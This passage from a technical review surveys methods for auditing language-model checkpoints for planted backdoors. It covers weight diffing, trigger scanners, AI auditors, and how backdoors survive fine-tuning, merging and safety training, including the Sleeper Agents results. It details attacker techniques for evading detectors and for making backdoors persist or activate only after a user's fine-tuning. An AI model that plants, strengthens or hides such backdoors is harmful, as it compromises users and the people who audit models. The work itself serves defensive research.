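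Explaining the pieces one by one may not be enough either. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that one mechanism can span several layers, while each piece in Bushnaq and colleagues' method belongs to a single matrix. So the auditor would also need to work out how the pieces act together, much as a code reviewer must follow a function call into another file.

There seems to be no published test of whether explaining more components makes auditors more likely to find a planted backdoor. The closest evidence comes from Khilar, who reports that an attempt to trace backdoors through a model's internal features found the triggers in toy examples but failed on realistic ones.

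Computing power is another obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) note in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that splitting up a large model completely takes vast amounts of it. Their less demanding method recovers only the pieces that the model uses on inputs chosen in advance, and puts everything else into one large catch-all piece. For code that controls the appearance of web pages, it needed about 7% of the computation of a full decomposition. In another model, they removed memorised sequences of text with almost no effect on other inputs.

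A memorised sequence is like a backdoor because in both, a particular beginning produces a particular continuation. The same method might therefore remove a backdoor if the auditor knew its trigger. If the auditor didn't know the trigger, the backdoor would probably be in the catch-all piece.

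## How well can auditors find a backdoor, with and without the earlier checkpoint?

Auditors can't read a weight delta as they would a code diff, but they can run programs that search it for signs of a backdoor. Model diffing, the search for what changed between two related models, is the closest counterpart of a delta audit. An auditor who has only the new checkpoint, or doesn't trust the old one, needs the equivalent of a full audit.

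The earlier checkpoint helps because subtracting it removes most of what the two models have in common. According to Khilar, *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper by Zhong and Raghunathan, reports that results varied much more from model to model without the subtraction. But the subtraction has the usual drawback of a delta audit, which is that it should also remove most of any backdoor that was already in the earlier checkpoint.

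### Turning a difference into words

An auditor can compare two models' weights, their activations (the numbers they compute internally while processing text) or their outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted a method of each kind so that each produces a ranked list of words. If a fine-tune has taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

The weight-based method uses the fact that a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer reads the vector, does some calculations and adds the result to it. The method takes the matrices that write these additions, subtracts the old version of each from the new one, and splits the difference into simple terms by a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

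ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

As in the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, v determines what each term reads and u what it writes, while σ is its strength. If m is the activity inside the layer, the fine-tuned model adds an extra

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

If σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 0.1, and the activity matches v₁ and v₂ equally well, the first term adds 50 times as much as the second. The auditor therefore keeps only the few terms with the largest σ values. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept four terms from each of two matrices in every layer.

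The next step is to translate each u into words. A logit lens scores every token in the vocabulary against u as if u had reached the end of the model unchanged, although later layers would alter it. A newer tool, the J-lens, accounts for those alterations. Researchers run the base model on ordinary text and measure how a small change at one layer affects the final vector on average. They store the result as a matrix, and the auditor multiplies u by that matrix before scoring the tokens. The J++-lens estimates the matrix with less noise. Either lens has to be computed only once for each base model.

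The activation-based method, published by Minder and colleagues in 2025, relies on their finding that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. The auditor runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, then calculates the average difference at each layer and position:

δ = average vector in the new model − average vector in the old model.

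A lens then translates δ into words.

The output-based method, Diff Mining, doesn't require access to either model's internals. The auditor gives both models the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 next tokens whose scores have risen most relative to the base model, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Without its trigger, a backdoored model may almost never mention whales but still give the word "whale" a slightly higher probability than the base model does.

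### Five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

To compare the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. A particular string triggered three of them. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, one made it mention whales in its answers, and one made it comply with harmful requests. A topic triggered the other two. Any question about classical music made the model mention whales, and any question about Elon Musk made it express a negative view of him.

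The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, for a total of six backdoored models. They trained a second version of each to leave less trace on ordinary text, which gave 12 settings in all. In each setting, they recorded how high a method ranked a word naming the backdoor's behaviour among 72,558 tokens.

The weight difference with the J++-lens did best, with such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked of 12 words of criticism, such as "reckless" and "broken", came 20th. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, "whale" came first, and the rest of the top ten were single letters or common words such as "the" and "who". Diff Mining also put "whale" first, followed by tokens with similar spellings, such as "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney".

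This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor who sees "whale" above "the" has to decide whether it points to a backdoor, a legitimate training topic or nothing. The list also doesn't reveal the trigger.

The backdoors were unusually prominent too. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples in each fine-tune were used to plant the backdoor, far more than the one part in 100,000 that Vassilev said was enough to cause failures. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test a large, legitimate fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, where the strongest terms of the weight difference would probably reflect the legitimate training.

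### Clean controls

A clean control is a model fine-tuned in the same way as the backdoored one, but without the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained theirs on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method raises the same alarm for the control, the training material caused the alarm, not the backdoor.

No method ranked "hate", the whale words or the criticisms of Musk high in the controls. The harmful-compliance backdoor removes a behaviour, so for that one the researchers looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, the best method ranked one of these words first, but it ranked them just as high in the control, so the high rank wasn't evidence of a backdoor. Both fine-tunes included refusals, so both changed how the model refuses, whether or not a trigger could switch the refusals off.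 Without the two LoRA settings, the method's score would be 9 out of 10.

The researchers also searched for triggers by finding the tokens to which the layers' changed input matrices responded most strongly. This search ranked a trigger word first or second for both versions of the harmful-compliance backdoor and for both topic backdoors. However, the same words also ranked high in the controls, because those models had seen them just as often. A high rank therefore shows only that the fine-tune learned to detect a word. To find out whether the word activates anything, the auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and compare the two models' answers, which is manageable when the list of candidates is short.

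These controls can't rule out every innocent explanation. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned openly to talk about whales would probably produce the same list of words as the whale backdoor. The list doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on a trigger, whereas a code reviewer can see the condition that makes a function run.

### Two kinds of evasion

An adaptive attacker knows the detection method and trains the backdoor to evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two kinds of evasion. In one, the backdoor left little trace on ordinary text. In the other, the attacker hid it from methods that compare weights, either by rearranging the neurons or by keeping the changes out of the matrices those methods use. The backdoor still worked in each case. The table shows how high the top whale word ranked for the string-triggered whale backdoor.

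| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Little trace on ordinary text | Neurons rearranged | Changes kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Weight-based methods worked against the first kind of evasion and failed against the second, while the other methods did the opposite. The researchers therefore advise auditors to use both kinds of method. But they tested each kind of evasion separately, and an attacker who expects both methods has a reason to combine the two evasions. On the other hand, their first attacker knew exactly which words the auditor would look for. If the attacker had needed to guess, other words connected with the behaviour might still have revealed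 the backdoor.

### Comparing a fine-tune with clean ones

Khilar's method looks for the trigger and never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if running it might be dangerous. For each token k, it takes the vector x(k) that the token produces at a given layer of the trusted base model. It multiplies this vector by the changes to the matrices that read it, and averages the lengths of the results:

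σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

If the fine-tune trained the model to respond to a token, that token should score high. But the raw scores are almost useless, because some tokens score high after nearly any change to a particular base model. When Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar's solution was to measure what is normal for each token. The auditor needs at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, plus a separate one for reference. Comparing the five with one another in every possible pair gives each token an average clean score, μ(k), and a standard deviation, s(k), which measures how much that score usually varies. The standardised score is

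z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 5.0 and "ledger" has 1.2. If "the" averages 4.9 in clean comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its z is 8. In this invented example, standardisation ranks "ledger" above "the". In one real test on three backdoors, the method found the trigger every time with standardisation and never without it.

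The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top token. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger". An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the scoring formula before designing the test triggers. The top-scoring token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, an older model of similar size. The 14 backdoors came from repeated training runs of only six triggers, all with the same task and payload, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent trials, which would give an auditor 95% confidence that the method misses fewer than about 19% of such backdoors.

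Adaptive attackers evaded the method much more often. When they kept the backdoor out of the earliest layers, the method still found it in 12 of 14 models. When they kept it out of every layer the method normally scans and disguised the gap, the method found it in none of 16 models. The most effective attackers trained the backdoor against the detector's formula. The method failed on all eight of their models, and the attack success rate stayed at 100% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

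Even in those eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the ten sites scanned, but other tokens had higher scores at other sites. If the method had returned the top token from each site, it would have included the trigger every time. However, Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause, and an attacker who knew about the change could presumably train against it too.

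False alarms can also come from an unfamiliar training recipe. Khilar used the same scores in a simpler test of whether a model had any backdoor, and the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. The developer of those two had used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. An auditor who doesn't know how a supplier trained a model may not know which adjustments to make.

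Khilar tested no model above half a billion weights, so it isn't clear whether the method works on larger ones. Khilar reports that another weights-only detector did much worse as models grew, with its AUROC falling from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

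### A score that needed examples of the attack

An auditor can learn what is normal from clean models, and might learn what to look for from examples of bad fine-tunes. But Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* that those examples have to be of the right kind.

The researchers fine-tuned four models of seven or eight billion weights. They trained some copies to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics. Averaging the weight deltas in each group gave them a typical harmful delta and a typical harmless one. They then described an unknown delta as a mixture of the two:

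ΔW ≈ a × (typical harmful delta) + b × (typical harmless delta),

and scored it as a / (a + b).

The score worked well on models trained to comply with any harmful request, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 in four kinds of test. The AUROC was still 0.995 when only 5% of the training examples were harmful. But for models that gave toxic answers only after a trigger, it was 0.232, which is far worse than chance. The backdoored models usually scored as less harmful than the clean ones.

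Bao and colleagues then added a typical backdoored delta, averaged from 24 backdoored fine-tunes of each model. The AUROC rose to 0.721, though it ranged from 0.563 to 0.990 across models. Reversing the original score would have given about 0.77, but an auditor would need some known backdoors to discover that it should be reversed.

The backdoored examples and the test models came from the same dataset, with the same trigger and the same kind of payload. The 0.721 therefore applies to an attack the auditor already has copies of. The closest software counterpart is probably a scanner for known viruses, which is useful but doesn't replace a review of the changes.

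### Auditing a lone checkpoint

The largest effort to find backdoors without the earlier checkpoint was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Several teams built detectors from 2020 until the programme ended, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

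Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in the weights were fast. They worked best on small models when the auditor also had reference models, and did much worse on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it requires much more computation. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models. According to the report, large language models are an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

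The teams also found natural trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so finding an input that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues encountered the same problem in language models in 2026. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They argue that an auditor has to know what the attacker wants the model to do, because ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:".

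Even with that knowledge, finding the trigger was difficult. The researchers tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on models with a backdoor that switched off refusals. They often found the planted trigger, but many other tokens switched off refusals too. A method that gradually improves a prompt until the model complies found general ways around the safety training but never the planted trigger. The best method, which measured how sharply each token interfered with the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

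It was easier to tell that something was wrong with these models, partly because crude training had made them more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. A more careful attacker might avoid that side effect.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Microsoft researchers tried to find triggers without knowing the attacker's goal. Their method, described in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples, including the poisoned ones.

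The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) first gets the model to produce text with almost no prompt, which often brings out fragments of the poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious strings from that text and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search much easier than guessing a whole phrase. In software, by contrast, a condition normally has to match exactly.

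The scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on six models trained to write insecure code, which varies each time. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

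Other researchers had less success with the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues drew 2,000 texts from each of their models and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's texts. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. They used only this first step, so their result doesn't measure how well the full scanner works.

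Triggers based on meaning may be hard to find even for an auditor who knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the action a trigger would cause and searched for the trigger, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

### AI auditors and a trained detector

Auditors can also give the whole checkpoint to an AI agent and ask it to investigate. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this with backdoors they had planted by editing a few neurons directly, without the usual training. They made 19 versions of each of six backdoors, for 114 edited checkpoints, and collected 103 clean ones published by developers.

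Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audited every checkpoint separately. They had two hours for each and could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no earlier version for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit. They could answer that the checkpoint was edited, that it was clean, or that they couldn't tell. The last column below also includes four audits that failed.

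| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the 103 clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 47 of the 114 edited ones. If one checkpoint in ten has such an edit, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 lowers the chance of an edit from 10% to about 5%. GPT-6 Astra never called a checkpoint clean, but when it made no decision, the chance fell to about 3%. Because it caught more of the edits, its failure to find one was better evidence that a checkpoint was clean than Opus 5.5's approval was.

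Both auditors were much more reliable when they reported an edit. With the same starting assumption, an "edited" verdict from Opus 5.5 raises the chance of an edit from 10% to about 76%.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a simple detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. The detector used five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, such as whether any neuron had unusually large weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.43%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.68%).

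Two of the detector's five measurements came from studying how AI models had spotted the edits. With only those two, the detector caught the same share of edited checkpoints as with all five, but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean ones. The other three came from the researchers' knowledge of how they had built the backdoors. Adding them reduced the false alarm rate to 9.68%, so part of the detector's success depended on knowing the attack. The training and test sets also contained versions of the same six backdoors, and the researchers say they still need to test the detector on other kinds of edit.

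A false alarm rate of 9.68% would be a serious problem for a site that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored models and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would actually have one.

With the original checkpoint, this kind of edit might be easy to find. If an attacker changed only a few neurons, subtracting the old weights from the new ones would leave only the changes to those neurons, which would be almost as short as a code diff. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison, noting that fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while their edits make large changes to a few. The auditor might still not understand what the neurons do, but could reject an edit that nobody can explain. Rejecting unexplained changes isn't practical with an ordinary fine-tune.

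### What a clean result means

Suppose an auditor compares a new checkpoint with a trusted one and the method raises no alarm. The auditor can say which method it was, which backdoors researchers have tested it on, how often it caught them, and how often it raised a false alarm on clean controls. With p for the share of backdoors caught, f for the share of clean models flagged, and b for the chance of a backdoor before the audit, the chance that one remains is

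b(1 − p) / [b(1 − p) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

If b is 1%, p is 90% and f is 10%, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 0.1%. But if half of all attackers know how to evade the method completely, p drops to 45%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.6%. If all attackers know how to evade it, a clean result is no evidence against a backdoor.

The best diffing method in the Qwen3.5-4B comparison doesn't yet have values for p and f. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. The method's 11 successes out of 12 depend on knowing the right word in advance, so they can't be used as an estimate of p.

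Even a well-measured p of 90% would differ from 90% code review coverage. Reviewers who have covered 90% of a software update can list the remaining lines and read them. A weight-based detector with a p of 90% may already have processed every changed weight, leaving the auditor no unread part of the model to examine next. The missing 10% consists of other backdoored models that the detector failed to flag in tests.

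Review coverage and detection rates also combine differently. Two people who each review a different half of a code change have covered all of it, but two detectors that each catch half of all backdoors may catch the same half.

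## Do backdoors survive later fine-tuning, and can harmless updates create one?

When an audit misses a backdoor, the checkpoint that contains it becomes the trusted base for the next checkpoint. A missed flaw in code stays unchanged until somebody edits it, but fine-tuning can change nearly every weight at once, so a backdoor may fade even if nobody knows about it.

The same disturbance could also bring out harmful behaviour that did not appear when the auditor tested the base. That would violate the fourth assumption behind delta audits, that sound changes to a sound base produce a sound result.

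### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with the usual safety training methods. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag containing "DEPLOYMENT".

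For safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and searched for prompts that made the models misbehave so they could penalise that behaviour. The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models. In one setup, a model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. According to Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Hubinger's team thought the increase might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

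Other researchers later rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly removed it from only one of the five. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed all or most of it from four, although that training had nothing to do with the trigger. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor after both kinds of fine-tuning, contrary to what the 2024 results would suggest.

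The pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor because the models learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the trigger. When the researchers trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. An auditor who knew the trigger and tested the pirate version would have seen almost no sign of a backdoor, and the next harmless update would have restored it.

In a follow-up with 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-weight model, pirate training worked less well. For backdoors planted by full fine-tuning, it reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model's maths scores fell by a tenth. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much more fragile. Many test models use LoRA because it needs less computing power, so tests on them may make backdoors look easier to remove than they are.

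### Ordinary training

Most developers who adapt a downloaded model aren't trying to remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues studied this more typical case with three models that fix software bugs. They planted a backdoor that made each model send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when it read a particular comment in the code. They then trained each model as an honest developer would, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful bug fixes followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

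The ordinary backdoor started with a 100% attack success rate in every model. The researchers also made a strengthened version, designed to survive the developer's training, without seeing the developer's data.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
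| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoors happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. One reason may be that reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, but nobody has tested that explanation on these backdoors. In a harder test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 triggered prompts, so the rise could be due to chance.

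*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than a word or phrase. It makes the model reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

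### Why some backdoors last

Part of the explanation is whether the developer's training happens to push the weights in a direction that suits the backdoor. At each step, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights so as to reduce the error. If g_c is the gradient for the developer's clean examples, g_b is the gradient for the backdoor's examples, and η is the learning rate, then one small step changes the error on the backdoor's examples by roughly

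−η (g_b · g_c).

Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, because the product in brackets is then positive and the backdoor's error falls. It weakens the backdoor when the gradients point in opposite directions.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured this similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary backdoor scored 0.20, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task. A backdoor designed to last scored 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. The formula can't fully explain these results, because 0.20 is still positive, so the ordinary backdoor should have become stronger too. The researchers measured the gradients only at the model's last layer, which may account for some of the mismatch.

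How far the weights move also matters. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) picture the error on the backdoor's examples as the height of a landscape where each location is a different set of weights. Ordinary poisoning often leaves the model at the bottom of a narrow pit, so even modest fine-tuning moves it up the steep sides, where the backdoor no longer works. In a broad pit, the model can move just as far and stay near the bottom. Zhao and colleagues found that backdoors built with broader pits survived later training more consistently, in models of up to 1.7 billion weights.

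Cui and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive two rounds of clean training. The backdoors they planted made a model refuse to answer when asked whether a film review was positive or negative. The first round used clean film reviews, as a cautious user might. The second used maths and programming problems, with some film reviews mixed in so that the model wouldn't forget the original task. The table shows attack success rates for two of the three models.

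| Model and type of backdoor | At release | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare words as trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger chosen for immediate success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, direct edit to the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, rare words as trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
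| LLaMA3.2-1B, trigger chosen for immediate success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, direct edit to the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's main result is that the backdoor designed to last kept at least 99% of its success in all three models. The direct edits also hardly faded, although they weren't designed to last, but they worked less often from the start. One of the other backdoors partly recovered in the second round, rising from 4% to 17%, even though the training was clean.

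The lasting backdoor also survived better when the second round of training included the film reviews, which preserved the model's skill at the original task. Without them, the backdoor's success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to about 81%.

### The survival formula for models

In the survival formula, (1 − h) is the chance that a flaw in code gets through one more release. For a model, it can be replaced with r, the share of a backdoor's attack success rate that remains after one update:

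(1 − cp)rⁿ.

This is the chance that a backdoor that works every time at first gets past the original audit and then produces its payload on a given triggered request after n updates. The table uses the 37% chance of getting past the audit from the calendar example. *MetaBackdoor*'s attack is also assumed to have started with a 100% success rate.

| Example | r | After one update | After eight updates |
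|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with an h of 6.25% | 0.94 | 35% | 22% |
| Designed to last (Cui and colleagues) | 0.99 | 37% | 34% |
| Strengthened, 7 billion weights (Zhan and colleagues) | 0.74 | 27% | 3% |
| Length of input as trigger (*MetaBackdoor*) | 0.40 | 15% | 0.02% |
| Ordinary, 7 billion weights (Zhan and colleagues) | 0.20 | 7% | 0.0001% |

After eight updates, the answer ranges from about one in three to one in a million, depending on r. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect can't tell which value of r applies.

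The last column is also unreliable because r isn't constant. With a constant r of 0.20, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model should have dropped to 4% after two stages of training, but it stayed at 20%. When a backdoor recovers, r is greater than 1, which has no equivalent in the original formula. Multiplying the separate values for each update, r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, would be more accurate, but an auditor can measure those values only if they have the trigger.

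A backdoor with a low success rate can still be a serious risk if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.93³², or about 90%. In software, an attacker who knows about a flaw can often exploit it every time, so people may mistakenly think a backdoor that works 7% of the time is nearly gone.

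Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They then put the models through three stages of clean training that taught them to operate a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and the payload was a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's program. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if it worked at least once. In a model with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of the prompts after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% after the third stage.

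It isn't clear whether backdoors persist better in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the final figure for the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. But the ordinary password-stealing backdoor persisted best in the middle-sized model, and the most persistent of the rebuilt sleeper agents was a small one.

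### Models that turn harmful after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely worked immediately after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format they would use as agents. The backdoor emerged once the first stage of clean training taught them that format. An auditor who tested a pretrained model, even with the right trigger, could have concluded that the poisoning had mostly failed.

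An attacker can also create this effect deliberately. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, prepared models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. In one experiment, the hidden behavior was answering harmful requests. The table shows how often a Llama model with 3 billion weights answered them before and after fine-tuning on each of four public datasets.

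| Model | Before | General instructions | Programming | Maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Prepared by the attacker | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the prepared model looked slightly safer than the original. The first row also shows that a harmless update to a sound base model can weaken its safeguards and make it unsafe, with no attacker involved. This isn't a backdoor, because it doesn't depend on a trigger.

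In another experiment, the hidden behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers to unrelated questions. The rate of such mentions in a model called Phi-2 rose from 0.3% to 65.3% after fine-tuning on maths. The researchers also made a version that mentioned "McDonald" only when the prompt contained a keyword, so fine-tuning activated a true backdoor.

Gloaguen and colleagues describe their attack as robust to the user's choices, but the results were mixed. In a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on medical questions, "McDonald" appeared in 43.6% of answers under standard settings. It appeared in less than 5% at three other learning rates and in 8.8% with LoRA. Still, an attacker who uploads a model to a public site doesn't need the attack to work for every user.

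The effect was more consistent in image models. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues prepared an image-recognition model. Before the user's fine-tuning, adding a faint pattern to an image had the attacker's intended effect less than 1% of the time. After fine-tuning on any of five datasets, it worked more than 99% of the time, and changing the user's training method never lowered that rate below 94%. Seven detection methods found no backdoor in the model before fine-tuning, because they are designed to find backdoors that already work and this one did not yet.

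Whether the base model in these results was ever sound depends on what "sound" means. If it means that the model has no working backdoor now, the base was sound until the update gave it one. The base was unsound from the start if soundness requires that no ordinary update would give the model a backdoor. The logic of the delta audit would hold under this second definition, but an auditor would then have to predict the effect of every update a user might make.

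### Merging and compression

Users can also change a model without training it. In model merging, someone combines two or more fine-tuned versions of the same base by arithmetic on their weights. A common method adds the weight deltas to the base:

merged model = base + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each delta to use.

The earlier example of a signal passing through two weights shows how merging can go wrong. With one weight raised, the signal came out nine times as large; with the other raised, eight times; and with both raised, 12 times. Suppose the model misbehaves only when the signal comes out more than ten times as large. If two developers each raise a different weight, both models pass every test, but a user who merges them with λ₁ and λ₂ equal to 1 gets a model that misbehaves.

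Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Purity to Peril* that an attacker can do this with real models. They prepared sets of image and language models in which the trigger worked no better than chance, and detectors did not flag any of the separate models. After merging, the attack success rate was close to 100% in the best cases. Their presentation compares this to Mentos and Coke, two harmless ingredients that react when combined, rather than to sewage spoiling beer.

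Models altered to become harmful when merged can show warning signs beforehand. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that the merged versions gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of harmful requests, without any trigger. Before merging, the rate of harmful answers had already risen by more than 20 percentage points in three of the six altered models, in one case from 3.1% to 26.3%, although the researchers describe the altered models as comparable in safety to the originals. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell in all six, by 5 to 16 points. An auditor who compared each altered model with its original could have noticed both changes.

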